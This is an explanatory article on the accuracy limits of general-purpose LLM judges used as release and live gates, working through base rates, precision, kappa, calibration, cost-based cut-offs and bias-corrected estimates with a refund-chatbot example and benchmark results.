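# General-purpose LLM judges as production gates: their accuracy limits and the calibrated alternatives

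## Judges, gates and the meanings of calibration

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to assess another language model's output and return a score or verdict, usually with a short explanation. Researchers first used judges to compare chatbots. Some companies now use them at gates, which are points where a verdict decides what happens next, such as whether a new version of a product ships or a single answer reaches the user. How accurate a judge has to be depends on the gate, and a general-purpose model with a general prompt may not be accurate enough for some gates.

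A gate should catch a chatbot answer that misstates a refund rule. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes such an answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's web page ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for more than $1,600 and applied for the reduced fare, and the airline refused. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what a chatbot told customers, and ordered it to pay $812.02.

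### From prompt to decision

Suppose the airline had placed a judge between the chatbot and the customer. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the documentation for a program that routes requests to language models, shows one way to do this. The judge model receives the conversation, the chatbot's reply and a list of weighted criteria. In the sample configuration, "Is the response helpful and correct?" counts for 60% and "Is the response professional and polite?" for 40%. The judge scores the reply from 0 to 100 on each criterion and gives a weighted overall score. If the overall score is below a cut-off, 80 by default, the software blocks the reply.

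The bereavement answer was courteous and specific, but wrong. Unless the conversation includes the fare rules, the judge can check the answer only against general knowledge. If it gives 90 for correctness and 95 for tone, the total is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 95 = 92, and the reply goes out. A much lower correctness score might not stop it either, because with full marks for tone, correctness has to fall below 67 to bring the total below 80. LiteLLM also lets the reply through if the call to the judge fails or returns something the software cannot parse.

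This is a generic judge: a general-purpose model with a general prompt, which nobody has trained for the task or checked against labels from it. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) prints a typical prompt in full. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and the judge must return one number from 1 to 10. A criterion for the refund task would be much narrower. In the refund-support example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the judge checks whether the agent's reply is based on the results of a policy look-up, and ordinary code checks whether the refund went through and stayed under a limit.

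Judges can also compare outputs. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J takes n candidate outputs and returns a result R. The judge assesses a single output when n = 1 and compares the outputs when n is larger, in which case R may be a set of scores, a ranking or a selection. A gate on live replies normally has n = 1, because the application has written only one reply.

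Comparing two answers tends to give steadier results than scoring each one directly, but it suits some questions better than others. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a practitioner's review of about two dozen papers, recommends comparison for tone or persuasiveness, and direct scoring for policy violations or faithfulness to a source. Checking a refund deadline calls for direct scoring, because the better of two replies may still state the wrong deadline. The two methods can also contradict each other. According to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a judge that scores one answer 5 and another 4 may not reliably prefer the first when it compares them.

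A judge may return pass or fail instead of a number. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a set of answers to questions from a course for engineers and product managers, recommends pass or fail because people label more consistently when they cannot choose the middle of a scale. With a number, the application's owners can move the gate's cut-off to accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed failures, without rewriting the prompt. This works only if the scores are spread out enough that moving the cut-off changes which outputs pass.

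### The 2023 result

The practice goes back to several papers from early 2023. In the best known, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had six chatbots answer 80 two-turn questions and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. OpenAI's GPT-4 made the same comparisons and agreed with the human votes 85% of the time. The people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

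Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. With both included, first-turn agreement drops to 66%, compared with 63% between people and 33% by chance. The votes record which answer people preferred, so they are weak evidence of whether a judge would notice a false refund rule. A smaller test in the same paper is more relevant. GPT-4 judged answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and its solution was added to the prompt as a reference. These results don't reflect what current models can do, but the benefit of giving a judge something to check against carries over to the fare rules.

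### Measuring a judge on refund answers

A failure is an output that the application's owners would not want to pass. Suppose a policy specialist labels 200 of the chatbot's refund answers, finds 40 failures, and then compares these labels with the judge's verdicts:

| | Specialist: failure | Specialist: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 30 | 20 |
| Judge passes | 10 | 140 |

The base rate, the share of answers that are failures before any gate acts, is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Recall is the share of failures that the judge flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The judge misses the other ten. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are failures, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The remaining 20 flags are false alarms, which make up 12.5% of the 160 acceptable answers. Precision drops as failures become rarer, even if the judge stays the same.

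Judge and specialist agree on 170 of the 200 answers. That is 85%, which sounds good until one notices that a judge that passed everything would reach 80%. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* warns against this trap and treats the failure as the "positive" class, the thing a gate is trying to detect. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by subtracting the agreement that chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

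The judge flags 25% of answers and the specialist 20%, so by chance they would both flag 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% and both pass 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, for a chance agreement of 65%. They actually agree on 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Chrome for Developers recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 between human experts before anyone builds a judge on their labels.

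Kappa still does not separate the two kinds of error. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* describes a test in which gpt-3.5-turbo, now obsolete, recognised over 95% of the summaries that were consistent with their source but only 30–60% of the inconsistent ones. The second figure matters more for a gate because it measures how many bad summaries the judge catches.

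### Three uses of a judge

An offline monitor scores outputs after delivery and sends flags to people, but doesn't block anything. A release gate tests a new version on a set of questions to determine whether it ships. A live gate determines whether a single output or action goes through. Vendors make similar distinctions. Comet contrasts blocking checks, which run on every request, with scoring a sample later. One of LangWatch's cases for blocking is when an agent promises a full refund it has no authority to give.

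| Use | Effect of a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | Someone reviews a reply that has already gone out | Reviewers lose time | Nobody notices, and the chatbot may repeat the error |
| Release gate | The new version waits | Developers lose time, and users keep the old version longer | Users meet the fault until developers roll the version back |
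| Live gate | The reply or action does not go through | A customer with a fair question gets a delay or a refusal | A customer acts on a wrong reply, and the company may have to pay |

A monitor cannot take back a reply that has been sent, but flagging it quickly can still limit the damage. Moffatt booked the outbound flight on the day of the chat and the return flight five days later, so a flag the next morning would have come too late for the outbound ticket but in time for the return.

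A release decision is easier to reverse. Developers can read the flagged answers, overrule the judge, or withdraw a version after launch, although they cannot take back what it told customers in the meantime. The decision also depends on the judge's overall result, which can be corrected statistically. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates from items labelled by both people and the judge, then uses them to remove the bias from that result. Suppose the refund judge flags 20% of a new version's answers. If it has a recall of 75% and wrongly flags 12.5% of acceptable answers, the corrected failure rate is (20 − 12.5) / (75 − 12.5), or 12%. This holds only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new version as on the labelled answers.

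Nothing comparable works for a single reply at a live gate. If the gate blocks a reply, the chatbot can try again or hand over to a person, but a customer who has read a wrong reply may already have spent money because of it. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* reports that teams treat false alarms from checks that act on live traffic as production bugs. Delay also matters. Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI* puts the limit for an unnoticeable check at 50–200 milliseconds, while two seconds is fine for scoring past traffic.

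### What people mean by "calibrated"

Much of the advice on fixing judges comes down to "calibrate them", and writers use the word for quite different procedures.

In work on LLM judges, "calibration" often means agreement with human labels. Anthropic advises developers to calibrate judges against human experts until the two seldom diverge. Langfuse, which makes tools for monitoring LLM applications, describes a calibration run that compares a judge's labels on support conversations with the labels its user expects. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses the term for a mapping that adjusts a judge's scores to fit human ratings without changing the model.

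In statistics, calibration usually means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses it this way: if a judge reports 90% confidence in each of 100 verdicts on refund answers, about 90 should be right. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied this and four other measures to 14 models. Judges tend to be overconfident.

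How well a judge's probabilities are calibrated does not determine how well it separates good answers from bad. If 80% of refund answers are acceptable, a judge that gives every answer an 80% chance of being acceptable is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the failures from the rest. A judge that gives every failure 90% and every acceptable answer 95% is badly calibrated, yet a cut-off between the two values would sort the answers without error. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) treats alignment with people and probabilistic calibration as separate goals, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) calls confidence a distinct measurement problem.

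A third usage refers to scored examples in the prompt. Lail calls an example "calibration context" when the judge receives it, already scored, before the answer it has to score. For the chatbot, this could be an old reply about refund deadlines with a mark of 3 out of 10. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also describes examples as calibrating a model toward a desired style of decision. Adding examples is not a measurement, so developers need labelled answers that are not in the prompt to find out whether the examples help. hamel.dev suggests using only 10–20% of the labels as examples and keeping the rest for refinement and a final test.

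*PRECISE* (2026) uses "well calibrated" even more loosely, for a judge that scores relevant search results near 1 and irrelevant ones near 0. This describes how well the scores separate the two groups. A "calibrated judge" may also be one that somebody has compared with experts, one whose confidence matches its accuracy, or one with an example in its prompt. Checking any of these claims for a given application requires a calibration set, meaning outputs from that application with trusted human labels.

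### The claim in dispute

Companies that sell specialised evaluators argue that generic judges are not accurate enough to gate traffic. Galileo blames production incidents on teams that let a logging judge block replies without changing its cut-off. Splunk's *How to Set Up Evals with LLM-as-Judge* presents a generic judge as a baseline and a domain-specific one as the way to reach production. These companies have a commercial interest in the argument, but some research supports it. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often prefer fine-tuned judges to prompted frontier models because the fine-tuned ones perform better at smaller sizes and resist common biases.

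Others hold that a strong model with a good prompt is enough. hamel.dev recommends starting with the most capable model available, giving it one narrow pass-or-fail question per type of failure, and checking its verdicts against human labels. A judge set up this way is no longer generic, and the same guide rejects ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness. hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* also advises almost never putting a slow or inconsistent LLM judge in the path of a live reply. The two camps therefore largely agree that an unchecked generic judge should not be a live gate. They disagree about whether a few hundred labels and a sharper prompt will bring a general model up to the standard a gate needs, or whether the job takes a model trained for it.

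## What rare failures demand of a gate

One in five of the refund answers failed. A chatbot that customers already use should fail far less often, and the rarer its failures are, the less likely it is that an answer the judge flags is a real failure.

### One judge at different base rates

At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 outputs include 100 failures. A judge with 90% recall flags 90 of them and passes the other 10. If its false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs it wrongly flags, is 10%, it also flags 990 of the 9,900 good outputs. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags are then correct, a precision of 8.3%. A live gate built on this judge would block 11 good outputs for every bad one.

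As with the refund answers, accuracy hides the problem: the judge is 90% accurate, while passing everything would be 99% accurate.

With base rate π, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Precision reaches 50% when false alarms and correct flags are equal in number. With 90 correct flags, the judge can afford only 90 false alarms among the 9,900 good outputs, a rate of about 0.9%. It would have to cut its false alarms to an eleventh without losing any recall. At a base rate of 10%, the original judge already has a precision of 50%:

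| Base rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy of passing everything | False-alarm rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 99.9% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 99% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Developers who test a judge on a set with many failures can therefore greatly overestimate its precision in production. They also need many labels to show that its false-alarm rate is low enough. If a judge flags none of 300 good outputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is still about 1%.

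Real judges are far from 0.9%. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gave twelve language models a general prompt and asked them to spot fabricated or incorrect entries in bibliographies. The precision column below applies the formula to four of these models, assuming 2% of citations are wrong, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
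|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |

Gemini has the best precision, although it misses more than half of the bad citations. A model with a higher ratio of recall to false-alarm rate has higher precision at any base rate, but how high also depends on the base rate. Newer models may do better, but at a recall of 90% they would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.8% for half their flags to be right. Most of the bad entries in this benchmark are artificial, so the exact rates may not carry over to real submissions. The rates also depend on the prompt. In a test on 150 entries, Kim and colleagues found that rewording it changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same problem in deployed products,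 where a false-alarm rate of just 1% can swamp the real failures.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

Researchers often report how well a judge ranks outputs. One common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen failure a worse score than a randomly chosen good output. A judge with a high AUC can still make a poor gate, because the AUC averages over all possible cut-offs, most of which are useless to a gate when failures are rare. Suppose a judge has an AUC of 0.95, and the scores of good and bad outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. Catching 90% of failures then means a false-alarm rate of about 15%. Moving the cut-off to lower the false-alarm rate to 0.9% reduces recall to about 48%.

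A gate's owners learn even less from tests in which a judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a judge scores a correct answer about refunds 70 and a wrong one 60. It is more generous on baggage, where it scores a correct answer 95 and a wrong one 85. It has ranked both pairs correctly, but no single cut-off separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. A cut-off of 65 lets the wrong baggage answer through, and a cut-off of 90 blocks the correct refund answer. A gate needs one cut-off that works for all prompts, or a separate cut-off for each kind of prompt and enough labels to set it.

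Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how different these two abilities can be. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in its scores. Landesberg studies picking the best of several answers, which depends on order within a prompt and "not absolute calibration". A gate needs absolute calibration rather than order within a prompt, so success at picking the best answer is weak evidence that a judge can serve as a gate.

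In the same experiment, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Moving a cut-off therefore has no effect until it passes one of those values, when the verdict can change on many outputs at once. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly broke most of the ties, but a live gate usually has only one answer to judge.

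### Setting the cut-off from costs

A precision of 8.3% does not rule out a gate, because one missed failure may cost far more than eleven false alarms. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best cut-off from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a particular output is a failure, M the cost of a missed failure and F the cost of a false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing, passing the output has an expected cost of pM and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Blocking is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

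p > F / (F + M)

Say a wrong refund answer costs the airline $800, about what the tribunal awarded Moffatt, and sending a good answer to a staff member costs $8 in staff time. The gate should then stop any reply whose chance of being wrong is above 8/808, or just under 1%, even though nearly all the replies close to that cut-off are fine. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank may be right to refuse even when it is probably legitimate.

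The costs must be measured from the same baseline. Staff who take over from the chatbot are paid whether or not its answer was wrong, so strictly M should be the loss from a wrong answer minus the cost of that staff time. The costs can also vary by case. A wrong answer about a $2,000 fare does more damage than one about a $90 fare, which justifies a lower cut-off for the expensive ticket.

All this assumes that p is a trustworthy probability, and a judge's score usually isn't one. Elkan discusses classifiers that rank cases well but give poor probabilities, and recommends finding their cut-off by experiment. For a judge, this means trying each possible cut-off on labelled outputs and choosing the one with the lowest average cost:

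cost per output = π(1 − r)M + (1 − π)fF

In the example with 10,000 outputs, having no gate costs 100 × $800 = $80,000. The judge reduces this to $15,920, which is 10 × $800 for the failures it misses plus 990 × $8 for its false alarms, so it is a good gate despite its low precision. If each false alarm instead loses the airline a customer worth $100, the total rises to $107,000 and the airline would do better without the gate.

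The judge breaks even when a missed failure costs 11 times as much as a false alarm. Above 891 times, sending every output to a person is cheaper than letting the judge pass any. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) found something similar in tests of models that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. When missed errors were very costly, checking longer stretches of work at a time was barely better than rejecting everything, and the results favoured a stronger check instead.

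The same paper expresses the costs as a weight, w = (1 − π)F / (πM), and the best cut-off maximises r − wf. When w = 1, this is recall minus the false-alarm rate, known as Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for choosing a judge to compare models, because it determines how much of a true difference in failure rates shows up in the judge's figures. If two models' failure rates differ by 10 points and J is 0.6, the judge will on average report a difference of 6 points.

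A judge with a higher J can be the worse gate. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 outputs, of which 83 are violations. Judge A catches 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and judge B catches 47 with 69. A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, but the lower precision, 32% against 41%. A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms, so A is the better gate only if a missed violation is worse than four false alarms. If violations fell to 1% of outputs and both judges kept their error rates, a missed violation would have to be worse than about 36 false alarms.

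A judge's probabilities also need converting when the base rate changes. Elkan gives a formula for this, provided that failures look the same in both settings and so do good outputs. Suppose a judge's probabilities are correct for the 200 refund answers, where 20% were failures. A reply with a 10% chance of failure there has only about a 0.45% chance in live traffic where 1% of replies fail. With the cut-off just under 1%, the gate would block this reply if it used the unconverted 10%, but it should pass it.

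### Correcting an average

The correction that brought the refund judge's 20% of flagged answers down to a failure rate of 12% uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* writes it in terms of pass rates:

corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In that paper, "positive" means a correct output, the reverse of the convention here. Its sensitivity is therefore the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Its specificity is the share of failures that the judge flags, which is called recall here.

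The judge in the main example passes 8,920 of 10,000 outputs, which gives a raw failure rate of 10.8%. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so the corrected pass rate is (0.892 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.792 / 0.80 = 0.99. The corrected failure rate is therefore 1%, which is the true rate.

Mixing up the two conventions does no harm in this example because the two rates are equal. But it gives the wrong pass rate for the refund judge, whose recall is 75% and false-alarm rate is 12.5%. Entering recall as sensitivity gives (0.80 + 0.875 − 1) / 0.625, or 108%, instead of 88%.

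Two things make the corrected figure uncertain. The judge has scored only a sample of what the new version might produce, and the people who estimated its sensitivity and specificity had a limited number of labelled outputs. The variance of the corrected pass rate θ contains both:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate among n outputs, q₀ is specificity, estimated from m₀ labelled failures, and q₁ is sensitivity, estimated from m₁ labelled good outputs. Having the judge score more outputs is cheap but shrinks only the first term, and the other two shrink only when people label more outputs.

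With 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled good outputs, the 95% interval in the example is about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate. The corrected failure rate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 8%. If the company's limit for a release is 2%, it cannot conclude from this result that the new version meets the limit. Having the judge score a million more outputs would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled good outputs. To narrow the interval to half a percentage point either side, people would have to label about 21,000 good outputs. They could get the same precision without the judge by labelling about 1,500 random outputs.

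*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when a judge is worth using. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90% and plenty of labels, the corrected estimate has lower variance than one from human labels alone only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. A product that rarely fails has a pass rate above this range, so its release gate would benefit from a judge only if the judge were much more accurate. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

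Very small calibration sets can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by Youden's J, so a given mistake in the judge's error rates distorts the corrected failure rate more when J is small. Suppose the new version of the refund chatbot writes longer answers, and the judge's false-alarm rate on them is 15% instead of 12.5%. If 12% of the answers are failures, the judge flags 22.2%. Correcting with the old error rates gives (22.2 − 12.5) / 62.5, or 15.5%, so a 2.5-point change in the false-alarm rate makes the estimated failure rate 3.5 points too high.

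*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison less accurate when developers measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for several models. The paper compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so the result looked conclusive, and a release gate that used it would have rejected the better model.

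Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is little better than guessing. These values were a warning sign. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's J for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting a corrected comparison.

Those checks looked much better in mathematics, but the correction still failed. Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead of the other model, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and neither interval included zero. Small improvements are common in software releases, so a release gate has to handle near-ties like this.

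One remedy is to label outputs from each version separately. PPI++ starts with the human-labelled pass rate for the version under test, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's pass rate on a large test set and its pass rate on the labelled outputs. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate relies only on the human labels. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula. In Fiedler's own test, PPI++ came within 1.2 points of the true gap in mathematics. In biology it got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

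*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports simulations in which the basic method behind PPI++ became biased when the labelled outputs had a different base rate from the test set, while the Rogan–Gladen formula did not. If a new version fails more or less often but the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on it, old labels therefore still work with Rogan–Gladen. If the new version's style affects the judge, developers need fresh labels. Developers have to label some of the new outputs to find out which case they are in.

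*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents constrained maximum likelihood, a method for getting more out of a small number of labels. It finds the combination of failure rate, recall and false-alarm rate that best explains the human labels and the judge's verdicts together. Recall and the false-alarm rate are limited to ranges that are plausible given the labelled outputs, by default 75% credible intervals. For the refund judge, which caught 30 of 40 failures and raised 20 false alarms among 160 good answers, recall would be limited to roughly 66% to 81% and the false-alarm rate to roughly 10% to 16%.

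These limits keep the estimate from drifting to implausible values when labels are few, but they introduce bias if the true rates fall outside the ranges. The range for the false-alarm rate matters most when failures are rare. At a base rate of 1%, an error in that rate distorts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in recall. Shen and colleagues report mean squared errors up to about 9% lower than those of competing methods on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. A version that treats outputs separately according to the judge's confidence achieved reductions of up to about 30%. Since mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is worth about as much as 10% more labels. That is useful, but it would not be enough in the 1% example, where the judge needs many times more labels than the company is likely to have.

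### What a corrected average leaves open

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses only totals. Shuffling the judge's 1,080 flags at random among the 10,000 outputs would change neither the observed pass rate nor, with the same error rates entered, the corrected failure rate. A release manager can use the correction to estimate that about 100 of the outputs are failures, but a live gate can't use it to find the 90 that are among the flags. However many labels go into the correction, each flagged output still has an 8.3% chance of being a failure and each passed output about a 0.1% chance. To do better on single outputs, the gate needs a judge that separates good from bad more sharply, or it must be able to leave some cases undecided. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) takes the second approach to bound the error rate among the verdicts that a judge does give.

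*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the daily share of views that go to content that breaks the site's rules. The model's labels feed this estimate and "trigger no enforcement actions against content or users". If the true share were 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about half of the detected violations false. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

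## Tests of general-purpose judges against human and factual labels

The judge with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate was a made-up example. Researchers measure the accuracy of real judges by comparing their scores with people's, or by giving them several answers and checking whether they pick the correct one. They also test whether a judge's verdict changes when they alter something that should not matter, such as the order of two answers. Many published scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better on the same questions.

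### Agreement with people

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, which include technical support questions and company filings. Three annotators with relevant expertise compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The models did the same task using a ready-made prompt. Each model scored every answer twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped, and the answer's final score from that model was the average of the two.

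Thirty-six models passed an initial screen, which required a model's scores to correlate at 0.80 or more with the average of the annotators' scores. But a constant error does not lower the correlation. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points lower than people do. It could have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45, and a gate that relied on its scores could block many good answers.

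The paper therefore also reports kappa, which averaged 0.801 between pairs of annotators. For the 36 models that passed the screen, kappa with the annotators ranged from 0.709 to 0.813. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, although it had written some of the answers, which may have helped it. GPT-4.5 scored 0.806, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.768 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 0.720. Newer models did not reliably score higher. Llama 3 70B, which is more than a year older than GPT-5, scored 0.811.

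Han and colleagues then put each model in a group with the three annotators. They classed 23 models as "human-like" because their agreement with the group was within one standard deviation of the human average, and four as "super-consistent" because their agreement was above that range. The standard deviation is only a rough estimate because it comes from three annotators.

These are good results for generic judges, but every judge was given a correct answer. A release gate can work this way because its owners can write reference answers for a fixed set of test questions. A live gate usually can't, because the airline doesn't have a correct answer on file for every question a customer might ask. If it did, the chatbot could send that answer directly.

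### Picking out the correct answer

Human labels become less trustworthy when answers are hard to check, because people may favour the longer or more plausible one. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) instead used questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam, logic, mathematics and programming questions several times, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the benchmark's 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, both written by GPT-4o, so a judge gets little help from differences in style.

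A judge sees each pair of answers twice, once in each order. It scores a point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. If it reverses its choice, it gets nothing. Tan and colleagues give the chance level as 50%, which is right for a judge that guesses once and keeps that answer when the order changes. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose whichever answer came first would score zero. A score below 50% can therefore come from inconsistency rather than a preference for wrong answers.

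| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

In all four rows, the prompt tells the judge to answer the question itself before comparing the two answers. When asked only for a preference, GPT-4o scored 50.9%.

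o3-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Raising its effort from low to high added 20 points in reasoning and 17 in coding, but less than 5 in knowledge. A judge can work out by careful thought whether a program is correct. It can't work out an airline's refund deadline that way.

Tan and colleagues also had the judges answer the questions without seeing the pairs. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them, close to its score of 56.6% as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but picked the correct program in only 64% of the pairs.

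If judging ability follows problem-solving ability, current models should score well above o3-mini on these pairs, but they would not necessarily be as good at judging current models' mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. A company that uses one model to both write and judge replies has the same problem, because the questions the model answers wrongly are also hard for it to judge. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) still tests judges on these two sets, so even recent JudgeBench scores can reflect how well judges catch the errors of 2024 models.

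*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses groups of four answers, only one of which is correct. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, which is further below a good score than the 50% it would get on pairs. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Malik and colleagues had general-purpose models pick the best of the four answers or rate each one separately, and reported whichever method worked better for each model.

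| Domain | Prompts | How the benchmark separates correct from incorrect answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models must agree on whether an answer is accurate | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Code checks a constraint, such as not using the letter "u" | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 89.8% | 74.9% |
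| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and manual checks | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Focus | 495 | Incorrect answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Ties | 102 | People wrote questions with several correct answers | 81.1% | 83.7% |
| Average of domains | 1,865 | | 79.5% | 76.5% |

The average weights each domain equally, so one Ties question counts almost five times as much as a Focus question. The lowest scores are for a task that a line of code could do, such as checking whether a reply contains the letter "u". Two language models produced the Factuality labels, and people spot-checked them. If a judge shares a mistaken belief with both models, the benchmark counts its error as correct.

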